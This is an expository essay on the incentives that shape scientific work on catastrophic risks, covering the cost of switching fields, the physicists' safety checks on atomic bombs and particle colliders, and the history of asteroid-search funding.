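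### Who moves when a field changes

Scientists sometimes find it hard to enter a subject they want to study. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields in which a leading scientist had died early. Myers recounts that scientists from neighbouring fields then moved in, which suggests that the leading scientist had kept them out by competing with them or acting as a gatekeeper. A new field without leading scientists may be easier to enter in this respect, but it also has fewer jobs and fewer people able to judge the work.

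A leading scientist who stays with the same subject can also fall behind. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, became dominant. They scored the similarity of each researcher's new papers to their old ones from 0 to 100. After 2012, ten more points of similarity was associated with 0.28 more papers a year at those conferences, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. The researchers who had been publishing most were the slowest to change.

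The citation penalty for not changing subject was close to zero until 2015 and grew afterwards. Someone who switched in 2013 could therefore expect to publish less straight away and to wait several years for more citations. The gain in citations is also less certain than the loss of papers. When Bao and colleagues matched researchers with similar records, those who kept their subject published 0.84 more papers a year, but the switchers' citation advantage was only about one percentile point and could have been due to chance.

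Changing field is a disadvantage even for people with almost no reputation to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American public university. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant was applying in a different subject from their last degree. After adjustment for grades, test scores and other differences, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with an overall admission rate of 15 per cent. This is equivalent to a drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale.

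Students who changed subject and enrolled were about 11 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time. They published about as much as other students and were no more likely to have an outstanding success. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage applicants faced in admission for changing subject, though this result was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance.

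Hill and colleagues found that established scientists who moved further from their past work had less success in publishing and fewer citations. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of their paper suggested, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain some of this. Deep learning was slow to bring rewards, which gives some support to the point about timing. The penalty for doctoral applicants looks small beside the price of getting an NIH scientist to change subject, although the two are measured on different scales. A new field can probably recruit students more easily than it can persuade professors to switch.

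### Why a subject is expensive to leave

A virologist might decide, fifteen years into her career, that another danger matters more than the one she studies. Much of her equipment and technical skill would be useless for the new problem, so she would publish little while she learned. That would make her next grant harder to win, and grant panels tend to mark down proposals that depart from established lines of work. Bao and colleagues, who review the evidence on this, add that journals often adapt to a new approach sooner than funders do, so she may be able to publish in her new subject before she can pay for a laboratory to work on it.

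A virologist who moves to a new field still has doctoral students who came to learn virology and need papers and references that virologists will respect. She can either abandon them or run two research programmes until they finish. The people who cite her, invite her to speak and recommend her for prizes know her for her old work, while in the new field she is a beginner whose CV looks unusual.

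A virologist may have reason to stay in her field even if she believes the danger is real. Suppose she does one unit of good a year in virology and could do two in the new subject, but only after five years of retraining in which she does none. If she is 45 and will retire at 65, she would do 30 units of good by moving and 20 by staying. If she is 57, she would do 6 by moving and 8 by staying. The break-even point is ten years before retirement. But the extra good goes almost entirely to other people, while she has to go through the unproductive years herself. She may well stay at either age, and we could infer little from that about how likely she thinks the disaster is.

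A permanent post protects a researcher's salary if she changes subject, but it does not guarantee her grants, her students' prospects or her standing. This weakens the prediction that researchers with permanent posts will be freer to take up a neglected risk. The most productive machine learning researchers, who had the most output to lose by changing subject, moved the least.

A scientist could also switch to a subject close to her own. Most machine learning researchers who changed subject kept some overlap with their old work, and a virologist could study engineered pandemics and still use most of what she knows. Risks close to an existing specialty should therefore attract researchers more easily than equally serious risks further from one.

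### When staying away is sensible

Much of this reluctance may be efficient. Fifteen years of training make the virologist better at virology than at anything else, and everyone would lose the work she could have done while she retrained. Most of the untried connections between chemicals are presumably not worth trying, and psychologists who avoid extrasensory perception may just be saving time. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, whom Kempner and colleagues discuss, uses the term "negative knowledge" for, among other things, an awareness of what isn't worth knowing, and deciding what to leave alone is part of a scientist's skill.

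This defence works best for lost skills. It works less well for lost standing, because a scientist's fall in status doesn't by itself make anyone else worse off. It partly justifies reviewers' distrust of newcomers. Students who change subject graduate more slowly, which gives reviewers some reason for caution, but the same caution can keep out people who would do well.

Scientists also sometimes avoid a problem for reasons unrelated to whether it can be solved. The cocaine researcher's group stayed away from a treatment he believed in, and the drug researcher who thought it unwise to study controlled drinking in the United States said that scientists in other countries often studied it. The judgement that a problem can't be solved is most trustworthy when capable people have tried and failed. If hardly anyone has worked on a risk, the belief that nothing can be done about it has been tested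 very little.

Funders can test whether the cost of changing subject keeps scientists away from a problem by offering to cover that cost. If they offer enough money for equipment, students and several years of slow progress, and good scientists still stay away, cost becomes a less likely explanation. It becomes more likely that the scientists doubt the problem can be solved or are strongly attached to their old subject. If they do come, cost was probably at least part of what had kept them away.

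## Physicists who checked whether their experiments could destroy the world

Physicists have twice investigated whether their own experiments might destroy the world. During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. From 1999, particle physicists asked whether two new accelerators could create something that would swallow the Earth. Hardly any of these scientists had to change fields to do this work. Very few believed such a disaster could happen, and most soon put the odds close to zero, so perceived probability can explain little of their effort.

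### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan the atomic bomb, which would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. Each fusion would release energy and might heat more nitrogen until that fused too, and the reaction could then spread around the world.

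In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan presents Hans Bethe's account of what happened after Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that this quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer once he got back. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded that they would need experiments to be sure. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a much fuller calculation.

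A fire spreads only if the burning material releases heat faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this test to the air in a classified report in 1946. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can leave a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, which heats the nuclei around it. Some of that heat passes to electrons, which then give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. They compared the two rates over a range of temperatures and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, though the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. They had deliberately overstated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows, and later measurements showed that they fuse less readily.

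Bethe (1946) offered the public a simpler comparison, between the air around a bomb and the centre of a star. The air would reach roughly a million degrees. The centre of a star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there fusion takes millions of years to use up the fuel. A star keeps burning because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot air or water would lose its radiation almost at once.

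Konopinski and his co-authors were less certain. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They wrote the report a year after Trinity, the first bomb test, although Bethe maintained that calculations had settled the matter before the test. He told Horgan that his only worry during the test was that a part he had helped design would fail.

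In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who helped take the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told the physicists directly what they were for. The physicists could therefore help determine whether the world could be destroyed this way without having any opinion on how likely that was. The laboratory's fusion experiments also supplied data for Teller's hydrogen bomb.

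### The disputed three in a million

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to Kent's account of it, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold, but Horgan gives one in three million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

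Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation produced the figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless. If so, it is reasonable evidence of the risk Compton thought worth taking in a war against Germany, though poor evidence of the actual chance of igniting the atmosphere.

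### A letter about a collider

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island that would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. The reader suggested that RHIC might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another possibility that worried people more. The collisions might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but within weeks the *Sunday Times* ran a headline saying that a "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

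Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three possibilities. One was that a collision could create a black hole, which they dismissed because gravity would be too weak by a factor of at least 10²². Another was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had already collided in similar ways about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe that could have affected us, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC.

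Most of the review was about strangelets. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk and a tiny lump of it could survive, form in a collision and carry a negative charge. A negative strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet, whereas a positive one would become surrounded by electrons and do no harm. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions was unlikely to hold, and some extremely unlikely.

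### What the Moon and the stars can show

The physicists also had evidence that depended less on theory. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at energies that earlier accelerators had reached. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

The weak point of this cosmic-ray argument is that a strangelet made on the Moon could move much faster than one made in a collider. When a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides down the road, but when two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, it stays roughly where they met. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon is like the moving car, so a strangelet it produced might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up against other nuclei before it could stop. A collider's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left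 almost at rest, intact and surrounded by matter to absorb. The Moon's survival would then be very weak evidence that RHIC is safe.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, dealt with this by looking at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on. Any slow strangelets they made would drift into the gas from which stars form and later destroy those stars, in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, the limit for RHIC is

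10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 50 million.

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this limit could fail too, because a strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay long before a star could form around it. They considered this highly contrived, and they objected to the worst-case approach itself, since anyone who makes pessimistic enough assumptions about physics can defeat any limit. They thought the theoretical arguments were enough.

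Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised a different problem. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are, because nobody is left to observe its destruction. This seems most damaging to the argument about empty space, because a change spreading at the speed of light would leave no witnesses. It matters less for distant stars, whose destruction we could watch. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's relatively late formation, and concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that the date of the Earth's formation provides no evidence about the rate.

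### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was designed to reach much higher energies. By then, Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes had weakened. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) attributes this to advances in string theory, an attempt to unify gravity with the other forces. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for a collision to create a microscopic black hole.

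CERN's management commissioned a safety report, published in 2003, and then an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Speed again complicated the comparison, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the planet, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

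Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took up this problem in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Their argument has several layers, each of which matters only if the one before it fails:

- Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. Physicists broadly agree on this, although no experiment has observed it directly.
- If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have slowed down and collected inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.
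- If they were both stable and neutral, they might grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. If they grew quickly, cosmic rays would also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Astronomers can see that such stars have lasted far too long for that.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

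### How small a risk is small enough

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk from RHIC might well be zero, but he objected to the claim that the upper limits on that risk were reassuring by themselves. With six billion people on Earth, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 120 lives. The most cautious limit in the RHIC review, about 1 in 100,000, allows an expected loss of 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

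He then compared these limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which do not accept more than about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that would typically kill around five people. The same expected loss spread over six billion people gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Dar and colleagues' limit on the risk works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, about two million times higher than the acceptable figure of about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent argued that counting future generations would lower the acceptable figure to around 10⁻²².

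The first version of the RHIC review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that the reviewers confused strong evidence against near-certain disaster with evidence that disaster was very unlikely. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have encountered some 10,000 of them by now. Its survival therefore rules out near-certainty, but is compatible with a 1-in-10,000 chance. The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. However, Kent understood that the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

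The physicists gave different replies. Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what risk would be acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments instead, a position Kent allowed might be defensible. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection is hard to accept, because the multiplication gives the expected number of deaths, although 120 is only an upper bound. Some people at the two laboratories suggested comparing the limits with the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a factory could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die naturally.

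### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general criticism. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. To get the actual probability, we also need the chance that the reasoning is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

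Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. For a world of 6.5 billion people, the expected loss rises from about 6.5 lives to about 650. Lowering the original estimate to Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total.

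A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals' papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable, but in 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Dar and colleagues derived their limit in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

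The case is weaker on the risk of disaster if the argument fails, because nobody knows how to estimate that risk. If it is also one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion and the correction makes no difference. Jaffe and colleagues had already noted that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray limits do not make dangerous strangelets more likely. The black hole case supports them a little, because Wilczek's original argument ran into problems but physicists had other strong reasons to think the LHC safe.

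Ord and colleagues answer that anyone who assumes a very low risk of disaster even if the safety case is flawed must justify that assumption. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Many physicists would presumably find that easy to believe. If society would tolerate only one expected death, the risk given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 650,000, and physicists would need an argument to be confident it was that low. Several independent arguments can justify that confidence, and Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. But the layers share some of the same physics, so one mistake could weaken more than one of them.

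The correction matters much less when the original estimate is high. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, and the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would change that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A guess about AI is much more likely to be badly wrong than a calculation in nuclear physics, and could be wrong in either direction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how the public should assess such risks, responds to the worry that people could forbid almost anything by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. It argues that this worry hardly applies to AI, where the claimed odds are "very far from tiny".

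### Why the physicists did the work

In each case somebody asked a question that was awkward to leave unanswered. Teller was a respected colleague, and the bomb project could hardly continue without checking. In 1946 the public was worried about the Navy's coming bomb tests, and Time reported that Bethe also reassured a Senate committee. In 1999 letters to a magazine and newspaper coverage put pressure on the physicists just as Brookhaven was preparing to switch on its collider.

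The physicists could also answer the question quickly, with methods they already used. Bethe seems to have finished by the time Oppenheimer returned from visiting Compton. Dar and colleagues had a paper ready by September 1999, and Marburger announced his panel's conclusions on 6 October, less than three months after the *Sunday Times* story. Both collider papers then appeared in physics journals, so the physicists who wrote them lost little by taking time away from other research.

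Incentives and professional identity seem to explain these checks better than perceived probability does. Bethe called atmospheric ignition "absolute nonsense", and Dar and colleagues described the strangelet scare as "characteristically millenarian", yet they all did the calculations. Probability may explain why most of them did no further work on these risks. Bethe ended his 1946 article by saying that war with atomic weapons was an immeasurably greater danger, and that he and his colleagues mainly wanted to draw attention to that. Few other catastrophic risks are so easy to check. AI researchers, for example, have no equivalent of the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those in particle accelerators.

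Most of the physicists who did the checking had an interest in the answer. Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote from CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked in CERN's theory division. One of the four was Mangano, whose own paper supplied much of the review's argument about black holes. These interests give outsiders a reason to want a second opinion, but they don't show that the physicists were wrong. Nor does an interest in a project guarantee a reassuring verdict. Biologists who reviewed their own plans for mirror bacteria, microbes made of mirror-image molecules, abandoned them.

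Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another argue that the experiment is dangerous, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other. Kent wanted laboratories to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it. Such experts are hard to find in particle physics, and Kent himself thanks CERN for financial support in his paper.

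## How asteroid impacts went from a joke to a funded search

The physicists who checked their own experiments could mostly finish within months and return to other work. Finding the asteroids that might hit the Earth takes decades, and in 1980 hardly anyone would pay for the telescopes and salaries it required. By December 2026, astronomers had catalogued more than 43,000 asteroids that pass near the Earth, and NASA had crashed a spacecraft into one to change its orbit. No asteroid killed anyone in those years, and experts' estimates of the danger hardly changed before the money arrived, so a change in perceived probability, at least among experts, can't explain why the funding came when it did.

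### A known danger that few people studied

Astronomers knew about the danger long before 1980. Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote in 1941 about the prospect of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a response to such an asteroid, but the study led nowhere, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in much of what followed.

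In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a layer of rock at Gubbio, Italy, was rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. Their work eventually made a modern impact easier to take seriously, but it may not have started NASA's interest. Outside advisers suggested the subject of impacts to NASA in June 1980, and Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarez work prompted the workshop NASA held at Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981.

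The Snowmass group's estimates of the danger were close to those of earlier decades. Its members drafted a 90-page report that never appeared. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much other work to finish it. Some people had suspected that NASA buried the report because it discussed nuclear explosives in space. So few people worked on the subject that Shoemaker's other commitments could delay it for years.

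Other scientists were not always welcoming. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, offered a talk on present-day impacts to a conference on the dinosaur extinction. The organisers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort their discussions, and then allowed a poster. The journal *Science* later declined to send the pair's paper on the hazard out for review, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

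### How an impact every 500,000 years compares with floods

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who ran the urn experiments on insurance, joined the two astronomers for a longer version of the calculation, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly through famine, because dust in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth and ruin harvests. They thought an asteroid slightly more than 1.5 kilometres wide would probably be enough. From the craters on the Moon, they estimated that one this size or larger hits the Earth about every 500,000 years. If it kills 1.5 billion people, the average toll is

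1,500,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 3,000 deaths a year.

With about 5.5 billion people alive, each person's chance of dying from an asteroid impact was roughly 1 in 2 million per year. Including deaths from the giant waves caused by ocean impacts, the chance over a lifetime was about 1 in 20,000.

| Type of impact | Average interval | Average deaths per impact | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
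| Like the Tunguska explosion in Siberia in 1908 | A few centuries | 14,000 | Tens |
| Just large enough for a global catastrophe | 500,000 years | 1.5 billion | About 3,000 |
| Like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 100 million years | 5 billion | About 50 |

The worst impacts contribute little to the total because they are so rare. The middle row contributes the most. A 1-in-20,000 chance of being killed by an impact over a 70-year life means about 180 deaths a year, on average, in a country of 250 million people, roughly the American population at the time. By comparison, floods killed an average of 142 Americans a year between 1966 and 1989, tornadoes 80 and hurricanes 27.

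The yearly average doesn't resemble any actual year, since almost every year has no deaths and one year in half a million has more than a billion. It is also uncertain, because Morrison and colleagues did not know how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Plausible answers put a person's lifetime chance of dying from an impact between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Chapman studied asteroid impacts for years, without funding for the work, though he did not think them the most important problem. He thought a better search was worth its cost but keeping defences ready on a launch pad was not, and he thought several other hazards, including disease and war, deserved more urgent attention.

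### Jokes and bombs

In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, and an exaggerated NASA press release about it made headlines around the world. American aerospace engineers lobbied Congress for a better search, and in 1990 a congressional committee directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. Morrison chaired the group that studied how to find them. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), estimated that finding nearly all the large ones would take several centuries at the existing rate. The group proposed six new telescopes that could finish the job in about 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

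Edward Teller dominated the deflection group's meeting at Los Alamos in January 1992. Fifty years earlier, he had asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Morrison (2003) recalls that a paper by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood claimed that asteroids 4 metres wide or larger struck about once a year and killed hundreds of people annually on average. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that asteroids that small don't get through the atmosphere, but most of the weapons scientists still presented schemes for shooting down 4-metre asteroids. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these were about the size of a nuclear missile. For large asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed.

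The organisers had kept journalists out, which made the press more suspicious. Newspapers asked whether the weapons laboratories were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War, and whether astronomers just wanted telescopes. Chapman describes the subject as having a "giggle factor" wherever it came up. When Vice President Dan Quayle raised the danger in a speech, columnists and comedians mocked him.

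NASA printed few copies of the two groups' reports and issued no press release. Wesley Huntress, the official who presented its position to Congress in 1993, thought the search competed with the basic research he favoured. NASA had reportedly found $1.5 million for searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 remained by the time it awarded the money.

### From a comet to a budget

In July 1994 comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the week of impacts was over. Shoemaker, again overcommitted, delivered it nearly a year late. The search would cost about $60 million over ten years and find two thirds of the threatening objects. NASA sent the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search, citing its budget. Congress held no hearings on the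 plan.

By 1998 NASA had nevertheless adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre wide, but it was spending only $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on searches. It paid a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, a search telescope in Arizona, and private donors covered most of the rest. Experts who met in March 1998 thought that with about $4 million a year, plus the cost of upgrading equipment, searchers might reach 90 per cent in 20 years.

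A few days before that meeting, astronomers had announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day. In May a House subcommittee criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard, and two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, drew large audiences that summer. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on the hazard and in July announced an office for near-Earth objects.

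By the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and had found less than a tenth of those about a kilometre wide. By February 2003 they knew of about 2,225 near-Earth objects, a broader category, according to Spaceflight Now's *Report recommends program to reduce asteroid threat*. A year later they had found well over half of the estimated 1,100 asteroids wider than a kilometre, according to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004). *Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) reports that by 2009, a year after the deadline, NASA had almost reached its goal of finding 90 per cent of them.

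A 2005 law extended the search to objects at least 140 metres wide and set a target of finding 90 per cent of them by 2020. The National Research Council said this might require new observatories, perhaps including one in space. NASA is still far from that target. Astronomers have found only about 30 per cent of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, on a Russian technology site. They have found 43,227 near-Earth asteroids in total, according to the *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre. They had found 2,698 of these since January 2026, a few hundred fewer than in 2025.

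The shortfall may not be neglect. Smaller asteroids do much less damage, and in 2013 NASA's head, Charles Bolden, told Congress that impacts were not a near-term worry (quoted in *Heaven Can't Wait*, Marks's 2015 critique of current policy). Specialists disagree about how much more to do. In Apollo Surveys' *Asteroids and Comets* (2022), several said there were too few telescopes, while the asteroid researcher Alan Harris thought existing and planned ones were adequate and suggested no greater effort.

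NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos. The collision shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes. A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026. Its first images show that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos with a crater as wide as the asteroid, while other parts look unchanged.

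### How the search lowered the estimated risk

The figure of 3,000 deaths a year partly reflected what astronomers didn't know. They can predict the paths of known asteroids very precisely, and nearly all of those asteroids will miss the Earth for the foreseeable future. But an asteroid that nobody has found yet has to count as a possible threat.

The Spaceguard group thought its telescopes could find about three quarters of the potentially dangerous objects. Most of the others were comets from the outer solar system, which appear with little warning. If every object the search found turned out to be harmless, the estimated risk would fall by three quarters, from 3,000 deaths a year to 750, without anyone moving an asteroid.

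If astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course, the estimate would jump, but there might be decades to act. Gregory Canavan, a Los Alamos scientist, explained in Time's *Look Out* that conventional explosives could deflect a small asteroid if it was still many orbits from hitting Earth, because the change in its path grows with each orbit.

A survey of AI systems or laboratories could not lower the estimated risk in this way, because it can't rule out a disaster caused by something nobody has built yet.

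### What explains the money

The events that drew public attention to asteroid impacts seem to have helped people who had a plan ready, but to have done little by themselves. Congress had asked for its first studies four years before the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and the plan it requested the week of the impact led to nothing once public interest faded. More action followed the false alarm of 1998, but NASA had already adopted its goal and chosen the date of its March meeting. The growth in AI safety work after 2022 may likewise owe something to earlier preparation as well as to the events that drew attention to it.

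Focusing events also don't explain the later history well. People's purchases of flood insurance drop off within a few years of a flood, but the asteroid search expanded. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, NASA set up a team to consider searching for smaller objects because the search for large ones was going well. In 2003 NASA compared the cost of such a search with the benefit of fewer unexpected collisions, and the law followed two years later.

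The search was cheap, and it was easy to tell when it had succeeded. In the 1990s, Sagan and Ostro argued that better knowledge of the hazard was well worth its low cost. If Shoemaker's $60 million plan prevented two thirds of the 3,000 expected deaths a year for a century, and engineers could deflect whatever it found, it would save an expected 200,000 lives at $300 each, before the cost of any deflection. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so the plan would look worthwhile even if the cost per life were a thousand times higher.

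Some astronomers also wanted to search for asteroids regardless of the danger. Tom Gehrels, who promoted Spacewatch, had studied asteroids since the 1950s, and a search finds scientifically interesting objects even if none of them is dangerous. He did not have to leave his field, as a virologist would to work on nuclear war. Planetary astronomers competing for the same grants were less keen, and many felt that looking for hazards wasn't proper basic research. The search was fairly cheap and used skills astronomers already had, which helps to explain who did the work and why it lasted. But this was also true before 1998, so it doesn't explain why the search got so little money then.

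In a 2007 sociological study, Felicity Mellor points to another possible cause, an alliance between astronomers and weapons laboratories looking for new work. The two groups met repeatedly in the early 1990s, and many weapons scientists were enthusiastic. But before the Los Alamos meeting, Gehrels, Shoemaker and others were already searching for asteroids, and Congress had already asked for both studies. The meeting seems to have set the search back, since Chapman gives Teller's proposals as one reason NASA avoided the subject.

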